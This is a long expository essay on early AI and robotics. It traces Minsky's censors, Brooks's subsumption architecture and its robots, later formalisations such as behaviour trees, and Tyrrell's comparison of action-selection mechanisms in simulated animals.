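The earlier a censor acts, the more states it has to recognise. Minsky gives no figures for this growth, but as an invented example, suppose that ten different states can lead into any given state. A suppressor has to recognise one state, the bad idea itself. A censor that acts one step earlier has to recognise ten, two steps earlier a hundred, and six steps earlier a million. These counts are upper limits, because different routes to a mistake often share states. Minsky guesses that a person may accumulate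 millions of censor memories in all, and one censor with a range of six steps could account for a million of them. He concludes that nobody could solve a hard problem with censors alone, and that a positive plan is also needed.

Acting early has another drawback, which Minsky does not calculate. Suppose each state also has ten ways out. A censor one step before the mistake blocks only the move that leads directly to it. A censor three steps before blocks a move with a hundred possible continuations, perhaps only one of which ends badly, and so rules out the other ninety-nine as well. In *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, an imaginary student raises a similar worry, suspecting that avoiding every mistake may do more harm than good because a mind that did so would hardly ever have a new idea. Minsky agrees that some experts know so many ways for a project to fail that they can no longer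 explore anything new.

Even so, he came to think that much of human knowledge is of this kind. Most expert systems of the time, programs that imitated specialists, consisted of positive rules such as "if X happens, do Y". Minsky objected in *Negative Expertise* that specialists also know what not to do, and that someone leaving a room does not consider jumping out of the window. He thought creative people stood out because they needed few attempts before a success, their censors having already removed most of the useless ones.

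The evidence for these mechanisms is thin. Minsky points out that an observer sees only what people do, and that introspection does not reveal thoughts that never occurred. He suspects that psychology neglected censors for this reason. It is also a reason for caution, since a theory with millions of unseen agents is hard to refute. The essay on jokes does make one testable prediction, that repeated jokes should stop being funny. Minsky notices that jokes about sex seem to be an exception, and suggests that the censors for that subject may be slow to learn. But the theory does not specify how fast censors learn, so he could explain any exception in the same way.

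The mind must also be able to turn its censors off. In section 27.3, Minsky says that someone sketching a long-range plan has to ignore small obstacles, and that too many active censors would keep them from finishing the sketch. *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors* describes a routine for this. The mind first shuts off most of its critics (Minsky's later name for all such agents) and collects ideas without checking whether they will work. Then it turns many of the critics back on to examine the ideas, picks one, and pursues it until a critic objects. Minsky thinks people often do this too quickly to notice.

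Minsky does not identify what switches the censors off. If it is another agent, that agent needs some way to tell an idea worth considering from one that a censor was right to block, which is the judgement the censors were supposed to make. He also sets no limit on how many censors it may turn off. In *Negative Expertise*, he suggests that when nearly all of them are off at once, the result is what people call mystical experience, in which a person feels that every problem is solved and sees no need to look for evidence.

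## Brooks's layered robots and the question of influence, 1985 to 2017

In September 1985, the year before Minsky's book came out, Brooks, another member of the MIT laboratory, published *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), a memo about a society of simple processes that a computer could run. He specified the processes, the wires between them and how one process overrides another, and tried the arrangement on a simulated robot. The journal version (Brooks, 1986) added results from a physical robot.

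Most mobile robots of the time sensed the room, built a model of it, planned a route through the model and then followed it. Such a robot could do nothing until every step worked, and the modelling was slow. In the late 1970s Hans Moravec's cart at Stanford covered a metre every fifteen minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019).

Brooks divided the problem by what the robot does. At level 0 it avoids contact with things, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels, which he had not yet built, went up to reasoning about how objects behave. He first built a complete control system for level 0, debugged it and never altered it afterwards. Then he added a layer for level 1, which could read data inside the lower layer and put its own data on the lower layer's wires. Brooks called this the *subsumption architecture*,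 because each layer takes over, or subsumes, the role of the one below, which keeps running.

### Modules, wires and time limits

Each layer consists of *modules*, which are agents in Minsky's sense. A module is a finite state machine, a device with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Brooks's modules can also store data and measure delays. In any state a module can send a message, calculate and store a value, test a condition to choose its next state, or wait for a message or the end of a delay. None needed more than sixteen states.

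The modules run at their own pace, share no memory and never acknowledge a message. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new one overwrites any the module has not yet read. Brooks noted that this happens "quite often". Losing a sonar reading does little harm, since a fresh one soon replaces it, but losing an essential message that is sent only once would matter.

Brooks gave modules two ways to overrule one another, both using extra wires added by the designer. In *inhibition*, a signal on a wire to a module's output blocks that output for a set time, and anything the module sends in the meantime is lost. In *suppression*, a signal on a wire to a module's input blocks the usual messages for a set time and goes into the module in their place. The overridden module receives no signal that its messages are being blocked.

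The length of the suppression period can determine which layer controls the robot. Brooks prints the line of code by which Avoid, a module in level 1, suppresses the commands that usually reach Turn, a module in level 0. Its time constant is 20.0, with no unit. Level 1 produces a new heading about every ten seconds, so if the constant means 20 seconds and each new message restarts the period, Avoid could block the usual commands indefinitely. If Avoid then stopped sending messages, those commands would stay blocked for up to 20 more seconds, even if somebody were walking toward the robot. A constant of two seconds would return control sooner, but the lower layer could then turn the robot off its heading for about eight seconds in every ten. Brooks had to choose a number for this period, and the designer of Minsky's cross-exclusion faces a similar choice about how firmly a winning agent should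 keep control.

### Three layers on one robot

The robot, later named Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and carried twelve sonar sensors. It communicated by radio with a larger computer, which did most of the processing.

In level 0, two modules drive the wheels. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and then passes the command to Forward, which drives it ahead. Turn ignores any command that arrives before the movement is finished. The Sonar module converts echoes into a map of nearby obstacles, which Collide and Feelforce use. Collide sends a halt signal to Forward whenever something is directly ahead, whether or not the robot is moving. Feelforce treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. When the total is large enough, the Runaway module tells Turn to head away. So the robot flees from an approaching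 person, and stops if this takes it toward a wall.

Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid treats that heading as a pull, adds it to the push from Feelforce, and sends the resulting direction to Turn, where it suppresses the command from Runaway. The robot still steers round obstacles because Avoid uses the same push that Runaway used. Collide works as before.

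No layer has priority everywhere in the wiring of Brooks's robot. Avoid has fixed priority over Runaway at the input to Turn, Collide can stop whatever movement results, and Avoid itself blends the desired heading with the obstacles. Blending is less dangerous here than for the robot at the post, because Collide can still halt the robot if the average direction is bad. Popular accounts often simplify this, as when MIT Technology Review describes a robot whose instinct to avoid obstacles overrides its other goals.

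Level 2 lets the robot pick a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays put, and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Another module, Pathplan, receives the chosen direction and distance and sends headings to Avoid, where they suppress those from Wander. Avoid may steer the robot round an obstacle, so the robot does not always follow Pathplan's headings exactly. Pathplan therefore relies on a module called Integrate, which adds up the wheels' actual movements. Once the robot is close to its goal, Pathplan stops sending headings and the robot goes back to wandering.

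### A goal behind a wall

Sometimes the sonar was wrong and level 2 chose a goal on the far side of a wall. Brooks reports that the robot usually drove toward the goal until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. The avoid module ignored any movement that would take less than about a second, so it then sent no command and the robot stood still.

Suppose the goal pulls the robot with a constant force of 4, the wall pushes back with a force of 4/*d*² at a distance of *d* metres, and Avoid ignores any total smaller than 1. Two metres from the wall the push is 1, which leaves a pull of 3, and the robot drives on. At 1.15 metres the push is about 3 and the remaining pull falls just below 1, so Avoid sends no command and the robot stops. Avoid would send no command anywhere between 1.15 and 0.89 metres, and closer than that it would send the robot back.

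Whenlook ends the stalemate by starting a new search when the robot is idle. It has no information about walls or why the robot stopped. The result resembles Minsky's principle of noncompromise, since a long deadlock passes control to a module outside the conflict, but nothing in the robot grows weaker. Whenlook only times how long the robot has been still, which makes it more like a very simple B-brain.

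Whenlook detects only stillness, so it misses other kinds of failure. If the robot drove back and forth between two headings, it would always be busy, and Whenlook would never start a new search. A new search could also choose the same false corridor again, and Brooks does not say how often the robot got away.

In modest tests, the robot wandered round a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours. Under level 0 it hit nothing in several hours, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". Two people working together could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. Level 2 was unfinished, and a sonar routine replaced the stereo vision Brooks had planned. In the simulator, which added errors of up to 5 per cent to each turn and movement, a special module supplied exact descriptions of two corridors. The tests are good evidence that layers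 can override one another without stopping the robot, but they give little indication of how many layers a designer could add.

### Fifty-seven machines and six legs

The next tests used more modules and a robot that was harder to control. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a six-legged robot, later known as Genghis, that was 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. One motor swung each leg back and forth, and another raised and lowered it. The robot's final network had 57 finite state machines, which Brooks added in eight steps without changing anything already in place.

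Thirty-two of these machines, five for each of the six legs and two for the whole body, are enough for walking. One of the two, which Brooks calls alpha balance, adds up how far forward or backward the legs have swung and signals all of them to move so that the sum returns to zero. The other sends signals to lift the legs in a fixed order. When a leg goes up, one of its own machines suppresses the message from alpha balance and swings the leg forward. This makes the sum positive, so alpha balance signals the legs to move back. The message does not reach the raised leg, but the legs on the ground push back and carry the body forward.

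This is a clearer case of useful conflict than anything on Allen. If alpha balance controlled the raised leg too, that leg would never get ahead of the body. Suppression exempts it from the rule that applies to the other five for exactly as long as it is in the air.

Brooks then made the robot steadier on rough ground. He tested it on a flat surface with a single obstacle five centimetres high, while a sensor recorded its pitch (how far it tipped forward or back) for 12 seconds. With simple walking, the standard deviation of the readings was 3.59 units on the sensor's scale. It fell to 2.33 after Brooks added machines that eased off any leg under too much load. But when the robot tipped steeply, these machines made the most heavily loaded legs give way, which tipped it further. Brooks added two more machines to inhibit the easing-off during a steep tilt, and the standard deviation fell to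 1.92. He does not report how many runs he made or how any other controller did on the same course.

The last machines let the robot follow people. One inhibits the signals that lift the legs unless infrared sensors have just detected something moving. Another shortens the backward swing of the legs on one side so that the robot turns toward the movement. The machines in the legs receive no information about a person.

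The 1989 robot also had a new timing rule, which Brooks credits to his student Jonathan Connell. A signal now blocks a wire for only two ticks of the robot's clock, or 0.08 seconds, so a module has to keep sending signals to keep control. If it fails or stops sending, control returns to the lower layer almost at once. Designers no longer have to choose a long time constant in advance, but a module that switches rapidly on and off now passes that switching on to the motors.

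Connell's own robot, Herbert, went furthest in doing without communication between modules. Its task was to wander through offices, take empty soda cans from desks and carry them back to where it had started. Its behaviour modules sent one another no messages. A fixed-priority network chose among their outputs, and no module could store anything for more than three seconds. The part that located a can lined the robot up in front of it but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. Herbert also used its hand as a memory. It chose one set of turnings when its fingers were apart and another when they were round a can, which was how it found its way back.

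This is close to Minsky's exploitation and fragile for the same reason, since the arm would start groping for a can whenever the wheels stopped for some other cause. Brooks (1991) reports in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, found them in some tens of trials and navigated for many hours, but did the whole task only once, in "one finale". He blames the robot's chips, which worked loose within about fifteen minutes. A single complete run is too little evidence to tell how much of the trouble came from the chips and how much from the design.

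### The question of influence

*Brooks and a robot having a hug*, a 2013 blog post, names Minsky as an inspiration for both Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The post quotes a passage from Brooks's essay *Intelligence without Representation* that describes a robot as a collection of competing behaviours with no central control. In the essay's next sentence, Brooks says that Minsky gives a similar account of how human behaviour arises, but he does not say there that he learned anything from Minsky.

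There is some circumstantial evidence for the claim. Minsky had been developing the theory in the same laboratory for more than a decade, so Brooks could have heard about it long before the book came out, and the 1985 date of his memo does little to rule out influence. Brooks's vocabulary is also circumstantial evidence. His 1986 paper ends by describing the control system as "a system of agents each busy with their own solipsist world", which is close to Minsky's use of "agents". Five years later Brooks found it unfortunate that others used the word for the parts of a single creature, and gave Minsky's agencies as his example.

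On the other hand, the 1986 paper does not cite Minsky or mention him in its acknowledgements, though Brooks readily credits other sources. He cites Herbert Simon for the idea that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment, and a study of pigeons for the point that animals have several separate senses of direction. He also left Minsky out in 1991, when he explained where the design came from. He wrote that he had reached it by repeatedly refining a program that kept a robot from bumping into people, and that it did not originally come from biology.

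In 2019 Brooks gave a different account, recalling that he spent December 1984 with his in-laws in Thailand, where he could not follow the conversation and watched the insects instead. They hunted, and they dodged his hand, with tiny brains that could not be doing the mathematics he was asking of his robots, so he concluded that they "must be organized differently".

The two accounts are compatible if Brooks concluded from the insects that a simpler design was possible and worked out the wiring through debugging. Still, the older account deserves more weight, because his memory of the period is not always exact. In the interview *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he said that his first robot ran on a tiny onboard processor, but according to his 1986 paper, a separate computer did most of the processing. Neither of his accounts of the origin mentions Minsky.

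Minsky showed no sign of seeing such robots as his theory put into practice. In a speech at Boston University in 2003, while Brooks was director of the MIT laboratory, Minsky said that the worst fad in the field had been "these stupid little robots". The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003) also quotes his complaint that graduate students were spending three years soldering and repairing robots "instead of making them smart". At a later MIT symposium, according to Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*, he complained about students' excitement over robots that dance or play soccer. Minsky does not name Brooks in these quotations, and he could have disliked work that he helped to inspire. But his remarks make it harder to present the robots as a continuation of his programme.

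On this evidence, the claim that Minsky inspired the subsumption architecture is unproven, and its strong form is probably wrong. Brooks worked among people who talked about minds as societies, and he may well have picked up the word "agents" from them. But the most important parts of his design, the timed wires and the layers that nobody alters, have no counterpart in Minsky's book.

### Fixed wires and learned censors

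The two schemes are most alike in their messages. Minsky thought his agents too simple to understand one another. Brooks gave his modules messages of 8 or 16 bits, sometimes of a single bit, with no meaning beyond what the sender and receiver did with them. In both, an agent that loses control can keep working. Minsky's child builds towers in its head after going to bed, and Brooks's Runaway module keeps computing escape routes that never reach the wheels.

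Minsky's society and Brooks's robots differ in how the winning agent is determined. In Minsky's society this depends on strengths that change with hunger or with the length of a quarrel, and agents can gain managers or learn censors that alter the result. In Brooks's robots the designer fixes the priorities in the wiring, so Avoid overrides Runaway for as long as the robot runs. The fixed arrangement is far easier to test, because an engineer can trace the wire responsible when the robot misbehaves, but the robot cannot discover that a priority was a mistake.

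Brooks and Pattie Maes programmed an early six-legged robot to learn when to move each leg. A switch on its belly signalled whenever the body dropped, and each leg's behaviours learned which combinations of activity to avoid. After about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot walked reliably with three legs up and three down. This is close to what Minsky wanted from a censor, though on a very small scale. The learning changed only when existing behaviours switched on. Brooks's group had not managed to make a robot learn new behaviours, and an attempt to evolve them in simulation failed.

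Brooks and Minsky also disagreed about what a mind needs besides agents. Bob Hearn, who has tried to combine the two approaches, writes that Brooks wants to get rid of the "cognition box", while "that is all Minsky cares about". Brooks rejected explicit goals and central models of the world, and argued that thought would appear without anybody programming it in. Minsky included managers in his society to explain reasoning like that of the children with the water jars. Brooks's robots never attempted a problem of that kind, so their success is not evidence against the managers.

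### The engineers' objections

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone of the US Naval Research Laboratory tested the architecture on a simulated aeroplane and reported the results in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991). They complained mainly that the layers are not really separate modules. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a designer cannot work on them independently, and a small change at the bottom may mean redesigning everything above it.

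In Allen, for example, Avoid takes its information about obstacles from Feelforce, which is inside level 0. If an engineer fitted better sonars and rescaled the forces, Runaway would need a new threshold, and so would Avoid, one layer up. Brooks's rule of never altering a finished layer prevents such changes from spreading only while the robot's body also stays the same. The rule held on the walking robot, where Brooks added all 57 machines without rewiring, but he was a single designer working on a single body.

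Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, had already answered some of the common complaints. He said that debugging had not been very difficult, because anyone can watch a robot go wrong. He answered the charge that his robots could not do some particular task by saying that nobody calls an elephant unintelligent for not playing chess. He admitted that he did not know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, or how to automate building the connections between them, and that his method, like the rules of thumb in conventional programs, came with no guarantee. These concessions are close to Hartley and Pipitone's objection.

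In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Erann Gat, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that subsumption robots had quickly overtaken the older kind at getting around without collisions, but that progress seemed to stop after Herbert. Gat blamed the lack of a way to manage complexity. By then many groups had settled on a different design with three layers. At the bottom, fast feedback loops run individual behaviours. In the middle, a sequencer remembers what has happened so far and selects the behaviour to run next, which brings back the manager that Brooks had removed. At the top, a slow planner works out what to do later.

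Brooks had rejected this kind of compromise well before Gat wrote, arguing in 1991 that adding a reasoning system on top of reactive layers only pushes the limits of the reasoning system a little further away. He denied that he secretly favoured a hybrid and had exaggerated for effect, and said that experiment would decide the question. In the interview he claimed a partial victory, since nearly everyone, including the Pathfinder mission to Mars, now used his approach or some variation of it for the lowest level, and kept the old methods on top "because that's what they know how to deal with". Both men can be right, since fast reflexes that need no model did become normal in robotics, and most engineers still wanted something above them to keep track of the task.

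Other critics disputed the need for robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but proposed using operating systems and databases as those environments because software experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat.

### Exact versions

Brooks's design meets most of the standard for a formalisation, since its states, update rules and overriding wires are exact enough to run, but it lacks a proved property. In 1990 Brooks thought that theorems about such systems were far off, because nobody knew how to formalise the interaction between a robot and its surroundings. Later researchers made progress by formalising less, in particular by leaving out the lossy wires.

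*Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture* (2004), by Eyal Amir and Pedrito Maynard-Zhang, reformulates Brooks's architecture in logic. Each layer is a set of statements in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their properties. Each layer also has its own theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from those statements. A higher layer overrides a lower one through default assumptions. For instance, the lower layer might have the default assumption that nobody has requested a heading, from which its prover derives that the robot should stay where it is. If the prover in the layer above derives that the robot should go north, the lower layer drops its assumption and its conclusion changes. The defaults rely on *circumscription*, which treats certain things as false unless the stated facts force them to be true.

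In Brooks's design, Runaway goes on issuing commands that a wire blocks, whereas in the logical version the lower layer receives a new fact and reaches a different conclusion by itself. Amir and Maynard-Zhang gave the scheme a formal semantics that defines which conclusions follow when layers disagree, and they used the scheme to control a real wheeled robot. However, theorem provers can be slow, and for full first-order logic no program can guarantee to finish on every question. Amir and Maynard-Zhang's experiments showed that the provers were fast enough for their robot's tasks, but did not establish a limit on how long the robot might take to react.

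Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren took a different approach in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* (2017), using *behaviour trees*, which computer game developers had adopted in the 2000s to control characters. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick travels from the root of the tree down to the actions at the ends of its branches. Each action that receives a tick reports Success, Failure or Running. Nodes between the root and the actions decide where the tick goes next. *Sequence* and *Fallback* nodes both try their branches in order, but a Sequence moves on only when a branch succeeds, and a Fallback only when a branch fails.

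Colledanchise and Ögren proved that a behaviour tree can reproduce any subsumption architecture. They define such an architecture as a ranked list of controllers, each of which outputs a command and a yes or no signal for whether it requests control. The highest-ranked controller with a yes controls the motors. The equivalent tree puts the controllers in rank order under one Fallback node, and each returns Running for yes and Failure for no. The tick passes every controller that returns Failure and stops at the first that returns Running, so the tree always sends the same command as the ranked list. Trees are also more general, because a Sequence can express "open the door, and once that has succeeded, drive through", which has no direct equivalent in the ranked list.

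The definition leaves out much of the 1986 robot, including time constants, lost messages, and modules like Avoid that read data from inside a lower layer. It is much closer to Herbert, whose fixed-priority network picked among modules that did not communicate. So the proof covers only the simplest kind of subsumption, not the interference that Hartley and Pipitone complained about.

Separating the parts cleanly makes it possible to prove safety properties. Colledanchise and Ögren considered a Sequence whose first branch is a guard, which runs whenever the robot is too near danger and reports Success once it is clear. They proved that the robot stays safe whatever the second branch does, provided that branch cannot cross the guard's safety margin in a single step. Suppose a robot must keep 30 centimetres from a post, and the guard reports Success only beyond 50 centimetres. If the second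 branch cannot move the robot more than 10 centimetres between ticks, the robot is at least 40 centimetres from the post when the guard takes over again. The guard therefore only has to keep the robot safe when it starts at least that far away. An engineer can replace the second branch with another that obeys the same limit without repeating the proof, which was never possible for the layers above Feelforce.

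Behaviour trees are now in common use. Nav2, the main navigation software for robots that run the open-source framework ROS 2, uses one to decide when to plan a path, when to follow it and when to try something else. If the robot gets stuck, the default tree has it clear obstacles from its map, turn on the spot, wait or back up, and then try again. Whenlook did this job for Allen, but it had to infer from the robot's stillness that something was wrong, whereas in a behaviour tree the part that fails reports Failure. Some robotics groups also have language models draft trees from instructions in plain English, since a person can read the result before the robot runs it.

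The designer still chooses the order of the tree's branches. Because every tick starts again at the root, the robot can switch back and forth between two branches whose conditions keep changing. To prevent this, the designer has to add a margin or a delay by hand, much as Brooks did with his time constants.

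## Choosing what to do next: simulated animals, 1988 to 2000

Brooks's wiring fixed which module would win each conflict. Other researchers of the late 1980s wanted the outcome to vary with an animal's needs and surroundings, as it does in Minsky's book, and they tested their rules on simulated animals. A simulated animal has no hardware to fail, and it can have many more needs than a robot with wheels and a ring of sonars. *Action selection* is the field's name for the problem of choosing, at each moment, one of the actions an animal could perform.

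Travers's thesis *Agar* (1989) turned Minsky's agents into short rules. Minsky supervised the thesis, which was part of an Apple project to let schoolchildren build artificial animals. Each agent has a condition, an action and a gate. In every cycle of the simulation, the agent's activation determines whether the gate lets the rule run. If the rule runs and its condition holds, the action moves the animal, or it raises or lowers the activation of other agents. Some agents have a built-in bias that keeps them running until another agent inhibits them.

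Several agents may call on the same motor agent in one cycle. For each motor agent, the programmer chooses whether it should act on the call with the highest priority, act on the first call, or add the calls together. The main example, an ant with about 40 agents, uses two of these methods. The agent that moves the ant forward uses priority. Stopping at a wall has priority 5, stopping behind another ant 4, following an odour trail 3, and ordinary wandering 1. The agent that turns the ant adds the calls. Food on the left produces a call to turn 10 degrees left, and food on the right a call to turn 10 degrees right. Food straight ahead sets off both sensors, so the calls cancel and the ant walks straight to it. Equal blending drove the robot in the first section into a post, but it works for the ant because the food lies between the two directions.

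A failed action usually changes nothing, so the same call is likely to win again in the next cycle. Travers therefore let an agent inhibit itself after it has been active for a set time, and stay dormant long enough for another to take over. This is simpler than Minsky's principle of noncompromise because it uses a timer on each agent without affecting its superior, but the programmer has to set the timer.

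### Maes's spreading activation

Pattie Maes, who also worked with Brooks, wanted to do without fixed priorities or managers. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) explicitly places the problem within Minsky's theory, so its debt to him is much clearer than in Brooks's case. The paper treats an animal or robot as a collection of *competence modules*, each with one skill. The choice of action emerges as the modules excite and inhibit one another.

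Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, sets out the algorithm step by step. Each module has a level of activation and three lists: preconditions, which must all be true before it can act; conditions it is likely to make true; and conditions it is likely to make false. Drink, for instance, has the precondition "water here" and makes "thirst quenched" true. Approach Water has the precondition "water in view" and makes "water here" true.

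Activation enters from outside in two ways. Each true precondition adds φ to the module that has it, and each active goal adds γ, scaled by the goal's strength, to any module that can achieve it. Goals also take activation away from modules that would undo them, in proportion to a third number, δ.

Activation then spreads along links that follow from the modules' lists, so the designer need not wire them. A module that lacks a precondition passes its full activation back to any module that can make that precondition true. A module that is ready to act passes activation forward, multiplied by φ/γ, to modules whose missing precondition it will supply. A module also removes activation, in proportion δ/γ, from any module that would make one of its true preconditions false. The sender keeps its own activation. When several modules share a condition, or one list has several entries, the network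 divides these amounts.

After each round, the network checks whether any module that is ready to act has activation above a threshold. If so, the strongest such module acts, and its activation drops to zero. If not, the threshold falls by a tenth and another round begins. Between actions, the network rescales all activation levels to keep their average constant.

Suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty, and is standing on food with water in view. Three modules, Eat, Drink and Approach Water, all start with zero activation. φ is 5 and γ is 10, so activation is halved when it passes forward. Each list has one entry, so the division changes nothing.

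| Round | Eat | Drink | Approach Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 2.5 = 22.5 | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 |
| 3 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 22.5 + 10 + 10 = 42.5 | 20 + 5 + 22.5 = 47.5 |

If the threshold starts at 30, it has dropped to 27 by the second round. Eat is above it, so the animal eats. If the threshold starts at 50, it is still 40.5 in the third round, when all three modules are above it. Drink cannot act because there is no water, and Approach Water beats Eat by 2.5, so the animal walks away from the food it is standing on. A high threshold is supposed to produce slower but better-considered choices, but here the extra rounds produce the worse choice.

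Approach Water overtakes Eat in the third round because Approach Water and Drink pass activation to each other, so their levels multiply from round to round. Eat has all its preconditions met and no such partner, so it gains the same 15 each time. An inhibitory link would only delay the overtaking. If Approach Water had "food here" on the list of things it makes false, and δ were 5, Eat would reduce Approach Water's activation by half of Eat's own level in each round. Approach Water would then overtake Eat in the fifth round instead of the third.

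### Putting off the decision

In the same year the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton published a design intended as an alternative to Brooks's subsumption architecture. It is a hierarchy, with needs such as food and safety at the top and actions such as "move north" at the bottom. In an older hierarchy like Tinbergen's, only the winning centre on each level influences the level below. Rosenblatt and Payton let every node stay active and send a positive or negative preference to each node beneath it. The system chooses only at the bottom, where it picks the action with the highest total.

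Suppose an animal has a cliff to its north and food to its west, and its need to avoid the cliff has a strength of 0.9 and its need for food 0.6. Under strict winner-take-all, the stronger need takes over completely and the animal runs south, directly away from the cliff, and gets no food, even though any direction except north would avoid the cliff. If both needs instead contribute to the score for each direction, the cliff adds −0.9 to north and nothing to the others, the food adds +0.6 to west, and the animal goes west.

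Rosenblatt and Payton's scheme gives each possible command its own total, whereas the blending that failed at the post averages the commands. At the post, one process would score "straight ahead" at −1, and the others would score left at 0.51 and right at 0.50, so the robot would turn left. It could still swing right a moment later, because the totals don't favour continuing what it has begun. The scheme fits Minsky's concession in 1988 that weighted comparisons probably matter most at the last step before an action.

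### Tyrrell's comparison

Toby Tyrrell, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, complained that theories of action selection existed "in a vacuum" because nobody had a way to compare them. He left out the subsumption architecture, which he regarded as a technique for building many different selection rules rather than a rule itself. To compare the others, he wrote a simulated world on a 25-by-25 grid, with two kinds of predator, several foods, water, dangerous places, harmless but clumsy animals, a den and potential mates.

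The simulated animal is a solitary male with thirteen problems to manage, among them eating, drinking, keeping clean, staying near cover, watching for predators and not getting lost. It lives for at most ten days of 500 time steps each. Its senses are unreliable, so it sometimes perceives a predator where there is none, and its memory of places fades. The score is the number of times it mates before it dies. Tyrrell tuned each mechanism by hand for about the same length of time, fixing small faults but leaving those in the basic design. He then ran each one about 1,650 times in the standard world, and about as often in each of three variants that altered perception, navigation or movement.

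| Mechanism | What controls the animal | Matings, standard world | Matings, mean of four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt and Payton, extended | The action with the best combined preferences | 8.09 | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need | 6.44 | 6.23 |
| Hierarchy with a winner on every level | The strongest option, level by level | 6.69 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | The need under the most accumulated pressure | 2.39 | 2.71 |
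| Maes's network | The strongest module that is ready to act | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first row shows the extended version of Rosenblatt and Payton's scheme. With plain addition, the scheme scored zero in every test. Moving serves many different needs, so the actions for moving collected preferences from all of them and always won, and the animal never stopped to eat or mate. Tyrrell extended the scheme by penalising options whose benefits are delayed or uncertain, such as exploring for food as opposed to eating it, and by replacing the sum with a compromise between the sum and the single largest preference.

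He made the second change because a sum can count one need several times. If an animal sees food to the west, remembers more food there and would also like to explore in that direction, all three preferences come from hunger, and one good meal would satisfy it. Adding preferences from different needs can also mislead the animal. A mate, a pool and some shade may all lie to the north-east, but an animal that sets off for all three will probably meet a predator or some other interruption before it has used them all.

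In the drives mechanism, which came second, the strongest need controls the whole body. The first version ignored what was nearby and dithered. In the revised version, a need's strength is 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × stimulus), where the stimulus measures how good and how close the nearest supply is. Suppose Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal has a hunger of 0.50 and a thirst of 0.49. It is standing on food with a stimulus of 1, and its memory of the lake gives a stimulus of 0.2. Hunger then has a strength of 0.95 and thirst 0.56. If thirst stays the same, the animal keeps eating until its hunger falls below about 0.29. Minsky left open how large the margin between rival needs should be. Here the margin depends on distance, because the animal eats for longer when its memory of the lake is fainter.

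Konrad Lorenz's model, which pictures a need as water collecting in a reservoir, did much worse. The animal's deficit controls how fast the water runs in, so the level depends on how long the need has lasted as well as on how serious it is now. Tyrrell found that the levels drifted away from the real deficits whatever inflow rates he chose, although the animals were unusually persistent in finishing what they started. Minsky's principle of noncompromise carries a similar risk, because an agent weakens the longer its subordinates have been in conflict, so its strength depends on past conflicts as well as on the animal's present state.

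### Why the network failed

Maes's network did worst by a wide margin. Tyrrell tried four versions of it and many parameter settings, and observed the fault in the worked example above. When the animal was about equally hungry and thirsty, with food underfoot and water in view, it set off for the water.

A second fault is how the network divides activation. Goals feed only the module that finishes a job, such as Eat, and activation passes backward from there to the preparatory modules. Approach Food receives it from three modules, for eating cereal, eating fruit and pouncing on prey. All three serve hunger, so the network should divide the total by three. Explore also receives it from several modules, but these serve hunger, thirst and mating, so the network should add the amounts. The links carry only a number, which doesn't show which case applies. This is a practical example of Minsky's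 objection that a total hides what went into it. Tyrrell settled for an average of the two rules, which worked badly. He admitted that his favoured hierarchy has a milder form of the same problem.

The network also treats conditions in the world as either true or false, so it cannot distinguish a little food from a lot. After the winning module acts, its activation drops to zero, so an animal that has just taken a bite is less likely to take another.

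Tyrrell acknowledged that the network may have done worse because it was the most precisely specified of the five, which left him less freedom to interpret it favourably. He also limited his verdict to animal-like problems with many competing goals, since Maes had reported good results on problems closer to planning. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, a later attempt to use the network for harder planning tasks, credits it with handling conflicting goals gracefully but criticises it because its modules cannot pass variables to one another. The two judgements are compatible if the network copes with a few goals and clear conditions but fails when thirteen problems compete at every step.

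### When the winner should not take all

Comparing the first and third rows of the table gives the clearest test of strict winner-takes-all. For the third row, Tyrrell kept the nodes, connections and weights of the extended Rosenblatt and Payton hierarchy below the top level. He let only one need through at the top, taking its strength from the drives mechanism, and had each lower node use its largest preference instead of a combination. He also removed the negative preferences. The score fell from 8.31 to 6.11, no better than the drives mechanism scored without a hierarchy.

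The loss varied widely between worlds. Where Tyrrell had altered movement, the version that combined preferences scored 13.38 and the version that did not scored 7.79. Where he had made it harder to see, the scores were 3.61 and 3.48, a difference small enough to be chance. Plausibly, compromise helps only when the animal has good information about its options. The test cannot separate the benefit of combining positive preferences from the benefit of vetoes, because he removed both at once. He had also tuned the weights for the combined version, which may have favoured it.

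Tyrrell also took evidence from Lorenz's descriptions of animals. When certain cichlid fish threaten each other across a border, each pushes forward with its tail while sculling backward with its front fins, and it sculls harder the further it intrudes. This is good evidence that a losing drive can still affect the muscles, as it can in Rosenblatt and Payton's hierarchy but not in Tinbergen's. It is weaker evidence that combining drives is efficient, because a fish that swims in both directions at once wastes effort.

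### Inhibition that tires

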